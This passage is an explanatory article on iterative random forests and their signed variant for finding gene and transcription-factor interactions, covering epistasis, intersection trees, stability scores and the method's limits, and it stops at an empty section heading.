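# Iterative random forests and the discovery of gene interactions

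## Gene interactions and why they are hard to find

The iterative random forest (iRF) is a method for finding groups of genes or proteins that jointly affect a biological outcome. Sumanta Basu, Karl Kumbier, James B. Brown and Bin Yu, who worked mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, published it in 2018. The method starts with a model that predicts the outcome, then identifies the measurements that the model repeatedly uses together.

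ChIP-seq, the main technique for measuring where proteins attach to DNA, covers one protein per experiment, but in a living cell these proteins work in combination. Iterative random forests were designed to recover those combinations. In the 2017 preprint of *iterative Random Forests to discover predictive and stable high-order interactions*, Basu, Kumbier and colleagues pointed out that existing tools either stopped at pairs or had to list every larger set. Researchers applied later versions of the method to human genetic data, including in a study of heart muscle.

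### Genes, switches and variants

A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell copies into RNA and, in most cases, translates into a protein. Nearly all cells in a body carry the same genes, so tissues differ largely because different genes are active in them. Transcription factors are proteins that bind DNA and help switch genes on or off. Many of them bind at enhancers, stretches of DNA that raise a gene's activity when the right proteins attach. In the early fruit-fly embryo, about 40 transcription factors lay out the body's pattern, and a single enhancer can respond to several of them at once.

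People also differ in the DNA itself. A single-nucleotide variant (SNV; many papers write SNP) is a difference between people at one letter, and each version of the letter is an allele. Since most chromosomes come in pairs, one from each parent, a person carries zero, one or two copies of a given allele. A locus is a region of the genome, which may be as small as one variant or as large as a gene and its surroundings. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so they are correlated across a population. Geneticists call this linkage disequilibrium. A variant that has no effect on a disease may therefore be associated with it because a nearby variant does have an effect.

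In a genome-wide association study (GWAS), researchers test variants one at a time for association with a trait such as blood pressure, usually in many thousands of people. They then add up the separate effects. As Mackay and Moore (2014) explain in *Why epistasis is important for tackling complex human disease genetics*, adding the effects assumes that each variant has the same effect whatever other variants the person carries. Epistasis occurs when a variant's effect depends on those other variants.

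### What counts as an interaction

A feature is any measured input, such as a variant or the amount of a bound protein. An interaction is a set of features whose joint effect on an outcome differs from the sum of their separate effects, and its order is the number of features in it. The invented figures below give the average value of three traits in people with neither, one or both of two variants.

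| | Neither | A only | B only | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Trait 2 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| Trait 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 60 |

In trait 1, A adds 10, B adds 20, and the two together add 30, so the effects are additive. In trait 2, A and B separately add the same amounts, but together they add 50, which is 20 more than the sum, so by the definition they interact. In ratios, however, A doubles trait 2, B triples it, and the two together multiply it by six, as two independent multipliers would. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so on the log scale trait 2 is additive and trait 1 is not.

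Rescaling cannot remove the interaction in Trait 3. Neither variant has an effect alone, so adding or multiplying their effects gives a prediction of 10 for people who carry both, and no rescaling that keeps the values in order can make 60 and 10 equal. Trait 3 is a special case, though. Whenever each variant raises the trait both alone and on top of the other, some order-preserving rescaling will make the four numbers additive. Behr, Kumbier and colleagues (2024) observe in *Learning epistatic polygenic phenotypes with Boolean interactions* that the usual statistical definition of an interaction, which goes back to the geneticist Ronald Fisher, does not specify the scale.

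The choice has large effects in real data. Yeast geneticists have made more than 20 million strains with one or two altered genes and measured how fast the colonies grow relative to normal yeast. If one alteration slows growth to 80% and another to 70%, an additive rule predicts 50% for the double mutant and a product rule 56%. Fuentes Valenzuela, Francois and Skotheim (2025), in *The Product neutrality function defining genetic interactions emerges from mechanistic models*, compared such predictions with the measurements. Among pairs whose fitter single mutant grew at 72% of the normal rate, the median error was 0.8% under the product rule and 9.8% under the additive one. An additive analysis would thus find a departure in the typical pair of genes, most of which have no special connection. (Individual pairs scattered widely around the median under either rule.)

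The same thing can happen in human data. Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, tested whether genetic effects on height differ between men and women, using about 300,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health database. They found very strong evidence of a difference when height was measured in centimetres (p = 2 × 10⁻²⁹), but no significant difference on the log scale (p = 0.09). A variant that makes people 1% taller adds more centimetres to men because men are taller on average. Costantino and colleagues expect the problem to be milder for interactions between two common variants, whose effects are usually weak. For example, two variants that each raise a trait by 1% together raise it by 2% if their effects add and by 2.01% if they multiply.

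For yes-or-no outcomes such as disease, researchers disagree about what counts as no interaction. Wright, Ziegler and König (2016), in *Do little interactions get lost in dark random forests?*, say there is no interaction when two variants each multiply the odds of disease by 1.5 and together multiply them by 2.25. Behr and colleagues measure additivity on the probability itself. If the baseline risk is 10%, each variant in Wright's example raises it to 14.3% and both together raise it to 20%, whereas adding the two separate increases gives 18.6%. These risks would therefore count as an interaction under Behr's definition but not under Wright's.

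### Statistical and biological epistasis

The word epistasis has had two meanings for about a century. William Bateson coined it for cases in which one locus hides the effect of another. In Labradors, for example, two non-working copies of one gene give a yellow coat, regardless of the dog's variants of the gene that otherwise determines whether the coat is black or brown. Fisher later used a nearly identical word, "epistacy", for departures from additivity in measured traits, and *Link Functions in Multi-Locus Genetic Models* traces some of the lasting confusion to the similarity between the two words. Biological epistasis now means that one gene's action depends on another's within a cell or organism. Statistical epistasis is the departure from additive effects across a population, and it varies with how common the variants are.

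In an example from Mackay and Moore, only people with two copies of allele A₂ and two copies of allele B₂ have a high risk of a disease. To put numbers on it, suppose that all of them fall ill, nobody else does, and the alleles combine at random. In a population where both alleles have a frequency of 10%, 1% of people carry two copies of B₂, so having two copies of A₂ raises the average risk from zero to 1%. In a population where both have a frequency of 80%, it raises the risk to 64%. A GWAS might find A₂ in the second population and miss it in the first, although the genes act identically in both.

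Most of the variation in such a case can therefore look additive. *The long-term effects of genomic selection* describes a breeding simulation in which gene actions that depended on other genes generated almost half of the variation in genetic value, yet statistical epistasis accounted for only 5% of the genetic variance. A small epistatic component in a population is weak evidence that genes act independently, but it is not evidence that they interact either. Mackay and Moore argue that epistasis must be common in humans because it is common in yeast, worms and flies, but they concede that many of the experiments in those species used mutations with much larger effects than ordinary variants have.

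### Too many combinations to test

Testing every possible set of features for interactions becomes impractical as the sets get larger. The number of sets of *s* features among *p* is *p*! / (*s*! (*p* − *s*)!), which grows very fast with *s*. One of the datasets in Basu and colleagues' paper has 253 features, each an experiment measuring a protein on the DNA or a chemical mark on the proteins that package it. A computer can work through the 31,878 pairs and about 2.7 million triples they form, but there are about 3.4 × 10¹¹ sets of six, which would take almost eleven years to test at a thousand per second.

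Even pairs of genetic variants are hard to search, because a million variants form 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, which Mackay and Moore round up to 10¹². An exhaustive search is still possible with enough computation. *Exhaustive Genome-Wide Search for SNP-SNP Interactions Across 10 Human Diseases* (Murk and DeWan, 2016) searched all pairs among some 300,000 variants, using data on 45,171 people. But so many tests produce some small p-values by chance. To keep the risk of even one false positive near 5% across 4.5 × 10¹⁰ pairs, the study used a p-value threshold of about 10⁻¹², compared with the customary 5 × 10⁻⁸ in a GWAS. An interaction will meet this stricter threshold only if it is strong or the sample is very large.

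A study may also include too few people with a given combination of genotypes, a problem that faster computers would not solve. If each of six unrelated variants has its relevant genotype in 10% of people, one person in a million has all six, and a study of 30,000 people will most likely include none of them.

Researchers have long used shortcuts, commonly keeping only the features with a clear effect of their own and testing combinations among those. This misses the pairs in Mackay and Moore's rare-allele example, where neither variant stands out alone. Other methods build sets up one feature at a time from small decision trees. Kumbier, Basu and colleagues (2018), in *Refining interaction search through signed iterative Random Forests*, note that such step-by-step searches take time proportional to *p*ˢ for sets of *s* features chosen from *p*, so every extra feature in the set multiplies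 the time by *p*. The way decision trees work allows iRF to search without listing the sets.

### Decision trees and random forests

A decision tree predicts an outcome through a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the features. The invented tree below uses the amounts of two proteins bound to a piece of DNA to predict whether that piece is an active enhancer.

```
Protein A at 5 or above?
 ├─ no  → 4% active: predict "inactive"
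 └─ yes → Protein B at 3 or above?
           ├─ no  → 8% active: predict "inactive"
           └─ yes → 70% active: predict "active"
```

The computer grows the tree from examples with known outcomes. At each branching point, it tries features and thresholds and keeps the split that makes the two resulting groups most uniform. The usual measure is the Gini impurity, which is 2*q*(1 − *q*) for a group in which a share *q* is active. It is 0.5 when half the group is active and zero when all or none of it is. The computer then splits each group again, and so on down to the end points, or leaves. The sequence of splits from the top to a leaf is a decision path.

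A single tree is unstable because changing a few observations can change the first split and everything below it. A random forest, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, combines the predictions of many trees and varies them in two ways. First, each tree grows on a bootstrap sample, a dataset of the original size made by drawing observations at random with replacement. For example, a sample drawn from observations 1 to 5 might contain 2, 2, 3, 5 and 5. In a large dataset, about 63% of the observations appear in a given sample, and researchers can test the tree on the rest. Second, each split considers only a random subset of the *p* features, by default about √*p* of them, or 16 out of 253. Basu and colleagues grew 500 trees per forest.

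Forests also suit the biology. Molecules often have little effect below a certain concentration and a large effect above it, and a decision tree can represent that jump with a threshold.

### Why a shared path is only a hint

The rightmost path in the small tree gives the rule "if A is at least 5 and B is at least 3, then predict 'active'". Kumbier and colleagues write any path in the form "if condition 1 & … & condition *k*, then response". This is a product of terms that each equal 1 when their condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the product is 0 if any condition fails. A path with six features therefore looks like an AND rule of order 6, and the computer finds it without listing the 3.4 × 10¹¹ possible sets.

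However, any path looks like this, even in a forest fitted to purely additive data. Suppose that 10% of enhancers are active when both proteins are scarce, 30% when only A is abundant, 40% when only B is, and 60% when both are. The effects are additive, since A always adds 20 percentage points and B always adds 30. A tree fitted to these figures will split on B and then on A in both branches, because a tree can represent a sum only by repeating a split. One of its paths is "B high and A high". To see that the proteins don't interact, one has to compare the branches and find that A adds the same amount in each. By contrast, the small tree above splits on B only where A is abundant.

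A decision tree can also miss a real interaction. Suppose the outcome occurs when exactly one of two features is high (an "exclusive or"), and each feature is high half the time. A first split on either feature leaves the two groups as mixed as before, so the algorithm may never choose that split and reach the second one, which would separate the cases perfectly.

Wright and colleagues tested how much this matters with simulated data on 1,000 people and, in most runs, 100 variants. They ranked pairs of variants by several scores meant to detect interactions in a random forest. In almost all scenarios, the scores ranked the chosen pair near the top more often when its two variants had only separate effects than when they had only an interaction. iRF uses different scores, but the cause lies in the trees, which iRF also uses. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that iRF does not distinguish additive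 from non-additive forms. *Epistasis regulates genetic control of cardiac hypertrophy*, the 2023 preprint of the heart study, describes features that often share a path only as "more likely to interact".

Behr and colleagues test this distinction by comparing two ways of predicting the probability of the outcome. The first is a sum of two trees, *T*(a) + *T*(b), each given one gene. The second is a single tree, *T*(a, b), given both. If the single tree predicts new data clearly better, the pair departs from additivity on the probability scale. They apply the test to candidates that iRF has already found.

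### The PCS framework

Yu's wider programme for data analysis shaped how iRF handles candidate interactions. She and Kumbier set it out in *Veridical Data Science* (2019) as three principles: predictability, computability and stability (PCS). A model should predict well before anyone interprets it, the computations should be feasible and include realistic simulations, and the result should survive reasonable changes to the data and the method. The motive was the poor record of published findings. Rewolinski and Yu (2025), in *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI*, cite evidence that only 11 to 25% of attempts at Amgen and Bayer to replicate major pre-clinical cancer discoveries succeeded. They also had graduate students clean the same medical dataset independently, and the students' differing choices changed the accuracy of later predictions about as much as bootstrap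 sampling did.

In iRF, stability mainly means that the search finds the same set of features again when it runs on new bootstrap samples. This guards against sampling flukes but does little to prevent mistaking the additive pair described above for an interaction, because two features with strong separate effects will share paths in nearly every sample. *Veridical Data Science* presents the three principles as minimum requirements, and meeting them does not settle whether two genes interact or only have additive effects.

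## How the search works, step by step

An iRF search grows a series of random forests, lists the features on their decision paths, and looks for sets of features that recur on many paths. It then repeats the search on resampled data to see which sets come back. Basu and colleagues published the procedure as pseudocode for yes-or-no outcomes. In outline:

```
w(1) = (1/p, ..., 1/p)

for k = 1 to K, on the full data:
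    grow a forest with feature weights w(k)
    w(k+1) = importance of each feature in that forest

for b = 1 to B, on bootstrap sample b:
    grow a forest with feature weights w(K)
    list the features on every path that leads to class C
    R(b) = the sets that random intersection trees find in this list

stability score of S = share of the B samples in which R(b) contains S
```

Here *p* is the number of features, and class *C* is the outcome under study, such as "active enhancer". The user chooses *K*, the number of forests in the first loop, and *B*, the number of bootstrap samples in the second.

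### Growing forests with changing weights

The first forest is an ordinary random forest, in which every feature is equally likely to be a candidate at each split. The computer then calculates each feature's importance, defined as the mean decrease in Gini impurity. Suppose a split on protein A divides 100 pieces of DNA, 40 of them active, into two groups of 50, one with 35 active pieces and the other with 5. The impurity before the split is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. The new groups have impurities of 0.42 and 0.18, which average 0.30, so the split lowers impurity by 0.18. If the tree started with 1,000 pieces, this split involves a tenth of them, so it adds 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.018 to A's importance in that tree. The computer sums these contributions over all splits on A in each tree, then averages the sums over the trees to get A's importance in the forest.

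In the next forest, the importances replace the equal weights. The probability of drawing feature *j* is its weight *w*ⱼ divided by the sum of all the weights, according to the R package's tutorial, *The R package iRF*. This makes a large difference when most features are irrelevant. The tutorial simulates 250 features, of which only three determine the outcome. With equal weights and 15 candidates per split, the chance that none of the three is a candidate is 83%, so most splits in the first forest must use an irrelevant feature. If each of the three still receives 10% of the total importance, each has at least a 79% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁵) of being a candidate at any given split in the second forest.

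A decision path can contain a set of four features only if all four become candidates for splits along the way, so finding large sets depends heavily on reweighting. Reweighting also helps features that have little effect on their own. Once strong features occupy the first splits, later splits occur within groups where a weaker partner may matter a great deal. In simulations, Basu and colleagues found that the features in the true rule, including those with weak effects on their own, moved up the trees from one iteration to the next.

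They call the procedure a soft dimension reduction because a feature with low importance becomes a candidate less often but stays in the data. But a feature that no tree in a forest uses has zero importance and therefore zero weight, so no later forest can draw it.

### From decision paths to sets of features

In the second loop, the computer follows each observation down each tree to its leaf. It records the set of features on the path and the leaf's prediction. A feature that appears twice on a path counts once. With 500 trees, the 3,912 training observations in the fruit-fly data give almost two million sets. The computer keeps the sets whose leaf predicts class *C*. For a continuous outcome such as height, it would keep the sets whose leaf prediction falls in a chosen range.

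Each observation contributes its own copy of the path, so a leaf with 200 observations counts 200 times as much as a leaf with one. Basu and colleagues mention that one could instead favour leaves that predict well. According to the README reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *iRF* page, the R package now weights each leaf by its size times its precision. The README also warns that the code has changed since the papers appeared.

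The conversion discards the thresholds and the direction of each split. Both "A is at least 5 and B is below 3" and "A is at least 5 and B is at least 3" become {A, B}. The later signed version (s-iRF) keeps the direction.

At this point, researchers can merge features that measure the same protein. Genomic datasets often contain several such measurements, and a tree may use any one of them. If they stayed separate, two proteins with three measurements each could appear as nine different pairs, each on only a few paths. Merging at this stage lets the trees use all the measurements while the sets list only the protein.

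### Random intersection trees

The next step is to find sets of features that occur together on many paths. iRF uses an algorithm from *Random Intersection Trees* (Shah and Meinshausen, 2013), designed for data in which every feature is either present or absent. The algorithm starts with all the features present in a randomly drawn observation and removes those missing from other randomly drawn observations, whereas most search methods build a set by adding features. iRF applies the algorithm to path sets instead of observations.

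Take five path sets, all from leaves that predict "active":

1. {A, B, C}
2. {A, B, D, E}
3. {A, C, F}
4. {A, B, E, F}
5. {B, D, F}

The prevalence of a set is the share of paths that contain it. {A, B} lies on paths 1, 2 and 4, so its prevalence is 0.6. No other pair exceeds 0.4, and {D, F} has a prevalence of 0.2. An intersection tree starts with one path set, draws a new one for each branch, and keeps only the features that both contain. One possible tree, with two levels below the start, is:

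```
start with set 2: {A, B, D, E}
 ├─ draw set 4 → {A, B, E}
 │    ├─ draw set 1 → {A, B}
 │    └─ draw set 3 → {A}
 └─ draw set 5 → {B, D}
      ├─ draw set 3 → { }
      └─ draw set 2 → {B, D}
```

The same set can be drawn more than once, as set 2 is here. The tree returns {A, B}, but also {B, D}, which lies on only two of the five paths. Adding levels makes such chance results rarer. A set survives a draw if the drawn path contains all its members, so its chance of surviving five independent draws is its prevalence to the fifth power. That is 0.6⁵, or about 0.08, for {A, B}, compared with 0.01 for {B, D} and 0.0003 for {D, F}.

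Basu and colleagues use trees of depth 5 in which each node has two children. Their pseudocode adds a starting set to the five levels, so each line of descent intersects six sets, and {A, B} survives a given line with probability 0.6⁶, or about 0.05. Each tree has 32 such lines, and the search grows 500 trees. Lines in the same tree share their early draws, so the probabilities must be calculated level by level. Let θ be the prevalence of the set, and let *r*ₔ be the probability that the set, if still present at a node with *d* levels to go, reaches at least one end point. Then *r*₀ = 1 and *r*ₔ = 1 − (1 − θ*r*ₔ₋₁)², and the probability that the set reaches at least one end point of the whole tree is θ*r*₅.

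| Prevalence | One line of six draws | One tree | 500 trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.7% | 38% | over 99.99% |
| 0.3 | 0.07% | 1.7% | 99.98% |
| 0.2 | 0.006% | 0.17% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 0.0001% | 0.003% | 1.5% |

With these settings, the search keeps nearly every set that lies on 30% of the paths and loses nearly every set that lies on 10%. A set is kept if the final intersection contains it, possibly with other features. Shah and Meinshausen point out that if a third feature nearly always accompanies A and B, the search tends to return all three together rather than the pair.

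The original algorithm also requires a set to be common in one class and rare in the other. The iRF pseudocode searches only the paths that lead to class *C* and doesn't make this comparison. A set that lies on most paths to both outcomes is therefore kept, and later versions of iRF add a score to detect such sets.

### Why the search is fast

Intersections shrink the sets very quickly, so almost all the computation happens at the top of the tree. If each of 253 features lies on 5% of paths, independently of the others, a path contains about 13 features on average, and the intersection of two paths contains about 0.6.

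Shah and Meinshausen also derived a bound on the computing time, assuming that the features outside the set occur independently of it. If δ is the prevalence of the most common single feature, and the number, depth and branching of the trees are chosen suitably, the time grows no faster than *p* to a power just above log θ / log δ. For a set with a prevalence of 0.05 and features with a prevalence of at most 0.1, that power is 1.3, whether the set has two members or six. Listing all sets of six would take time proportional to *p*⁶. If a pair occurs only as often as chance would produce, its prevalence is δ², the power is 2, and the method has no advantage over testing every pair. The bound may not hold for iRF's fixed default settings.

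Shah and Meinshausen tested the algorithm on finished games of tic-tac-toe, coded as 18 yes-or-no features (black or white on each of nine squares). There are 16 winning lines, eight for each player, and knowing any single square is little help in predicting who won. After they added 100 irrelevant features, all 16 lines were among the 40 patterns that the algorithm returned most often. A simple classifier built from the patterns made no errors even with 400 irrelevant features, whereas a random forest made more errors once there were more than about 100 irrelevant features.

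iRF gives up part of this advantage, because it intersects decision paths and not the raw data. Shah and Meinshausen describe two features that always agree in one class and are unrelated in the other, while each feature on its own is equally common in both. Their algorithm can find the pair in the raw data in nearly linear time, but decision trees do poorly because neither feature looks useful for a first split. If the trees do not put the pair on their paths, the intersections cannot recover it. What iRF gains is the ability to handle continuous measurements, since the trees choose the thresholds from the data.

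### The stability score

Each forest already grows every tree on its own bootstrap sample. The second loop adds an outer layer, in which the computer resamples the whole dataset *B* times and searches each sample separately. The stability score of a set *S* is

sta(*S*) = (1/*B*) × ∑ 1[*S* ∈ *R*(*b*)], summed over *b* = 1, …, *B*,

where 1[…] equals 1 if the search of sample *b* returned *S* and 0 otherwise. A set that comes back in 28 of 30 samples scores 0.93.

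The score is imprecise when there are few bootstrap samples. If the search returns a set half the time in the long run, the set's score has a standard error of 0.16 with 10 samples and 0.09 with 30, so a score just above 0.5 could easily have fallen below it. Many users still apply a cut-off of 0.5. For example, *Specific histone modifications associate with alternative exon selection during mammalian development* used 10 iterations and 30 bootstrap samples, and treats interactions scoring above 0.5 as "meaningful". The definition of the score does not tie 0.5 to a particular rate of false positives.

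The score is also a poor guide to how strong an effect is. It counts the samples in which a set was returned, regardless of how many intersection trees returned it. According to the table above, sets with prevalences of 0.3 and 0.6 would both survive in nearly every sample, so both could score close to 1. Small sets have an advantage because whenever a large set survives an intersection, all its subsets do too. In the splicing data, a set of six features scored 0.5, while two of its five-feature subsets scored 1.0.

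Basu and colleagues therefore proposed two more measures, both based on prediction. Conditional prediction keeps the predictions of leaves whose paths contain the whole set and replaces all others with the overall share of positive cases. If the forest still predicts well, the set contributes a lot. Permutation importance shuffles the values of every feature outside the set, so that only the set's features carry information. Conditional prediction tends to favour small sets, because more leaves have paths that contain them, while permutation importance tends to favour large sets, because more features keep their true values.

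The most important limitation of the stability score comes from the order of the two loops. The computer calculates the weights once, on the full data, and uses them in all *B* samples. If an irrelevant feature happens to be associated with the outcome in the full data and gains a high weight, it will be a frequent candidate in every bootstrap forest, even those grown on samples in which the association is weaker. The score therefore measures how stable the final search is for a given set of weights, but does not test the reweighting itself. Testing the reweighting would require repeating the first loop inside every bootstrap sample, which would take 150 forests instead of 35 with *K* = 5 and *B* = 30.

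### Choosing the settings

| Setting | Value in the 2018 work | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Trees per forest | 500 | How steady the importances and paths are |
| Candidates per split | √*p* | How often a relevant feature is available |
| Tree size | Split until leaves are pure | How many features a path can hold |
| Intersection trees | 500 | How rare a set can be and still come back |
| Their depth | 5 | How strictly the search removes rare sets and stray features |
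| Children per node | 2 | How many chances a set has to survive |
| Bootstrap samples, *B* | 10 to 30 | Precision of the stability score |
| Forests in the first loop, *K* | Chosen by cross-validation | How strongly the trees focus on a few features |

Basu and colleagues varied these settings on their fly and splicing data, and the most stable sets stayed the most stable. Changing the shape of the intersection trees had the largest effect. Some sets that scored high at the default settings scored lower when each node had only one child, and some that scored high at depth 3 scored lower in deeper trees. Both effects follow from the survival formula. With one child per node, a set with a prevalence of 0.3 would survive in only 31% of searches instead of nearly all. At depth 3, a set with a prevalence of 0.1 would survive in 31% of searches instead of 1.5%.

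The number of iterations, *K*, is harder to choose. Basu and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, in which the computer fits the model to four fifths of the data, tests it on the remaining fifth, and repeats this for each fifth in turn. They chose five iterations for the fly data and two for the splicing data. However, prediction accuracy may hardly depend on *K*. On the held-out fly data, their measure of accuracy, the area under the precision-recall curve, was 0.5 after each of the five iterations, while the number of three-feature sets with a stability score above 0.5 rose from zero to nine. Accuracy alone therefore could not have shown which of these lists to trust. Basu and colleagues suggest that a criterion combining accuracy with the stability of the estimates would be more principled.

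By default, the current R package grows five forests of 500 trees and 500 intersection trees of depth 5, according to the help page for its main function, *iRF*. It differs from the published settings in one important respect, which is that it uses a single bootstrap sample unless the user asks for more. With *B* = 1, every set the search returns has a stability score of exactly 1. The package also returns signed interactions by default, but users have to switch on the option that selects the most accurate iteration. Kim and Shah's *Package 'FSInteract'* documents the earlier package for random intersection trees alone, which defaults to 100 trees of depth 10, with five branches per node.

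### What the simulations tested

Basu and colleagues developed iRF on simulated data, for which they knew the right answer. The datasets had 100 to 5,000 observations and 50 to 2,500 features. They generated the outcomes with seven models built from AND, OR and XOR rules. An AND rule of order 4 requires four particular features to exceed a threshold, an OR rule requires at least one of them to do so, and an XOR rule requires an odd number. To add noise, they swapped the outcome labels of up to 30% of the observations. They counted a returned set of features as correct if all of them belonged to the rule and as false otherwise.

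The first tests used rules that combined four of 50 features, with 20% of the labels swapped. Without reweighting (*K* = 1), the search never returned the complete set of four. After four or five iterations, the complete set was always the most stable set of its size, given enough observations. The largest samples had 500 observations for the AND and OR rules and 1,000 for XOR.

A harder test used an XOR rule involving 8 of 100 features, with 5,000 observations and 10 to 20% of the labels swapped. With reweighting, the search recovered all eight features, although less often as the noise increased. It returned no correct set of more than two features without reweighting.

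iRF succeeded on XOR rules in these simulations because each feature was high less than half the time. When each feature is high exactly half the time, a tree cannot find a first split. For the order-8 rule, Basu and colleagues used a threshold that each feature exceeds about 15% of the time. Before any label swapping, the outcome then has a probability of 54% when a given feature is high and 46% when it is low, and this small separate effect gives the trees a starting point. Basu and colleagues expect iRF to perform worse when no feature in the interaction has such an effect, particularly if there are many more features than observations.

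Basu and colleagues also tested the highest noise level and the largest rule in separate experiments. They swapped 30% of the labels only for an AND rule of order 4, with 500 observations and either 1,000 or 2,500 features. At 20% noise, the search often returned the full rule as the most stable set after more than three iterations. At 30%, recovery improved with each iteration but was never perfect.

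Two further experiments show how reweighting can make the search miss interactions. In one, an XOR rule of order 8 determined the outcome for some observations, and an AND rule of order 4 on different features determined it for the rest. When each rule applied to half the data, the search recovered the AND rule perfectly and missed the XOR rule. When the XOR rule applied to 90% of the data, the result was the reverse. iRF uses the same feature weights for the whole dataset, so features that matter strongly in one part crowd out features that matter in another. If two groups of proteins activate different enhancers, iRF may report only the group whose proteins have stronger individual effects.

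The other experiment used blocks of ten correlated features. With a correlation of 0.25, the results hardly changed. At 0.75, the search returned the complete order-8 rule only at the fifth iteration, along with many more false sets, because the trees often used an irrelevant feature in place of a relevant one with similar values. This matters especially for genetic data, where linkage disequilibrium makes variants correlated.

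Basu and colleagues also ran a more realistic test on the fly data. They kept the real measurements of transcription-factor binding but replaced the outcome with an AND rule involving five of the proteins. With reweighting, the search recovered far more of the larger correct sets but also returned many false ones. The false sets mostly had low stability scores, and the correct sets scored consistently higher. In some versions of this test, the overall ranking got worse between the second and fifth iterations.

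All seven models used threshold rules, which decision trees represent well. None had purely additive effects, so the simulations do not show how often iRF would return a set of features whose effects merely add up. *Provable Boolean interaction recovery from tree ensemble obtained via random forests* (Behr, Wang and colleagues, 2022) later gave theoretical results for methods of this type, again for Boolean rules.

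### Limits on order and form

A search can return a set of features only if they fit on one path. Each split divides the observations, so a tree grown on *n* observations typically has a depth on the order of log₂(*n*), which is about 9 for 500 observations and 12 for 5,000. Basu and colleagues note that this depth limits the order of the interactions iRF can detect. The practical limit is lower, because paths also contain irrelevant features and repeated splits on the same feature. Raising the limit by one would require roughly twice as many observations.

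The procedure also has no step that could separate additive from non-additive effects. If the trees are given only the additive pair from the earlier example, every path splits on both proteins. The pair then remains after every intersection in every bootstrap sample, so its stability score is 1, the highest score a real interaction could get.

### Computing time and software

A complete search takes *K* + *B* forests and *B* rounds of intersections. Behr and colleagues describe it as a key benefit that the amount of computation does not grow exponentially with the size of the interaction. Basu and colleagues compared iRF with RuleFit3, which builds interactions up step by step, using 10 to 80 features of the fly data. iRF's running time rose linearly with the number of features, while RuleFit3's rose much faster even though it looked only for sets of up to three. Both predicted about equally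 well. On the splicing data, with 11,911 observations and 270 features by the supplement's count, iRF took 27 minutes on a 24-core server and used about 500 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has.

*iRF* (Basu, Kumbier and colleagues, 2018) describes the first R package, which Basu and Kumbier wrote. It combines existing code for random forests and random intersection trees. Version 2.0.0 dates from 2017. When CRAN, the main archive of R packages, checked it in February 2022, the checks ended in errors on eight of 13 system configurations (CRAN, 2022). Version 3.0.0 is available on GitHub (Basu and Kumbier, *sumbose/iRF*). That repository was last changed in March 2021 and has four open issues, according to Ecosyste.ms' *JOSS* listing, which tracks the activity of software projects. The repository's README directs users to Kumbier's iRF2.0 repository for installation.

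Yu's group also maintains a Python version on GitHub, but its installation instructions specify Python 3.6, which the Python developers stopped supporting in 2021. The instructions also list the usual one-line installation as outdated. Anyone starting a new analysis should expect to spend time getting old code to run and record which version they used.

To handle much larger datasets, Cliff, Romero and colleagues rewrote the method for supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, as described in *A High-Performance Computing Implementation of Iterative Random Forest* (2019). Their version can analyse more than a million genetic variants at once. They also used it to build networks of 40,000 or more genes by predicting each gene's activity from that of all the others.

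## Adding direction and screening out spurious interactions

iRF can report that an enhancer's activity depends on proteins A and B, but the set {A, B} leaves open how it depends on them. Kumbier and colleagues illustrate the problem with three rules. Under an AND rule, the enhancer is active only when both proteins are abundant. Under an OR rule, one abundant protein is enough. Under the third rule, which they label XOR, activity occurs when both proteins are abundant or both are scarce. (Swapping the labels "high" and "low" for one protein turns this into the usual "exclusive or".)

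The three rules require different experiments. Suppose both proteins are abundant and the enhancer is active, and a researcher then lowers the level of one protein or both.

| Rule | Lower A only | Lower B only | Lower both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | inactive | inactive | inactive |
| OR | active | active | inactive |
| XOR | inactive | inactive | active |

Lowering one protein at a time gives the same result under AND and XOR, and lowering both at once gives the same result under AND and OR. A researcher who knows only that A and B matter together would have to do all three experiments.

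### Signed features and signed interactions

The signed iterative random forest (s-iRF) keeps the direction of each split. A signed feature combines a feature with the branch an observation took, written A+ if the value of A was at or above the threshold and A− if it was below. A signed interaction is a set of signed features. The path "A is at least 5 and B is below 3" becomes {A+, B−}, while "A is at least 5 and B is at least 3" becomes {A+, B+}. The conversion still discards the thresholds, so a tree that splits A at 5 and one that splits it at 5.4 yield the same signed feature.

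Deep trees often split on the same feature several times along a path. s-iRF keeps only the direction of the first split, so a path that requires A to be at least 5 and later below 8 counts as A+. A protein that works only at intermediate concentrations will therefore look like one that works at high or low concentrations. Kumbier and colleagues found that the simplified rules predicted about as well as the full ones.

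After the search, researchers can return to the thresholds to show how the prediction changes with the amount of each protein. They collect every leaf whose path contains the signed interaction, apply only the conditions on the interaction's features, and add up the leaves' predictions, giving larger leaves more weight. The result is a smooth surface that can only rise or only fall along each feature, so it cannot show an intermediate optimum either.

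Kumbier and colleagues suggest reading a plus as a sign of a potential activator and a minus as a sign of a potential repressor. Their own enhancer data show the limits of that reading. After screening, they report 41 signed interactions among fruit-fly transcription factors, and every member of every set has a plus. They explain that a protein has to bind a piece of DNA somewhere in the embryo in order to regulate it. But repressors have to bind too, and Giant and Krüppel, which repress each other's genes, both appear with a plus. (Minus signs are common in their second analysis, which predicts where in the embryo genes are active.)

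### Why the search stays fast

A pair has four signed forms: {A+, B+}, {A+, B−}, {A−, B+} and {A−, B−}. A set of *s* features has 2ˢ forms, or 64 for a set of six. With 253 features, this raises the number of possible sets of six from 3.4 × 10¹¹ to 2.2 × 10¹³. The amount of computation stays of the same order because random intersection trees never list the possibilities. Each path still contributes one set with one sign per feature, so the number of sets to intersect and their sizes stay the same.

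Adding signs makes each set rarer. A path that contains both A and B contains exactly one of the four signed forms, so the prevalence of the unsigned pair is the sum of the signed forms' prevalences. Suppose that {A, B} lies on 40% of the paths to active leaves, half of them with {A+, B+} and half with {A−, B−}. With the default 500 intersection trees, the search would return the unsigned pair almost every time, but each of these two signed forms in only 58% of searches. For the fly data, Kumbier and colleagues used 2,500 intersection trees, which would raise the 58% to about 99%. They wanted a long list of candidates to filter afterwards.

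### Prevalence and precision

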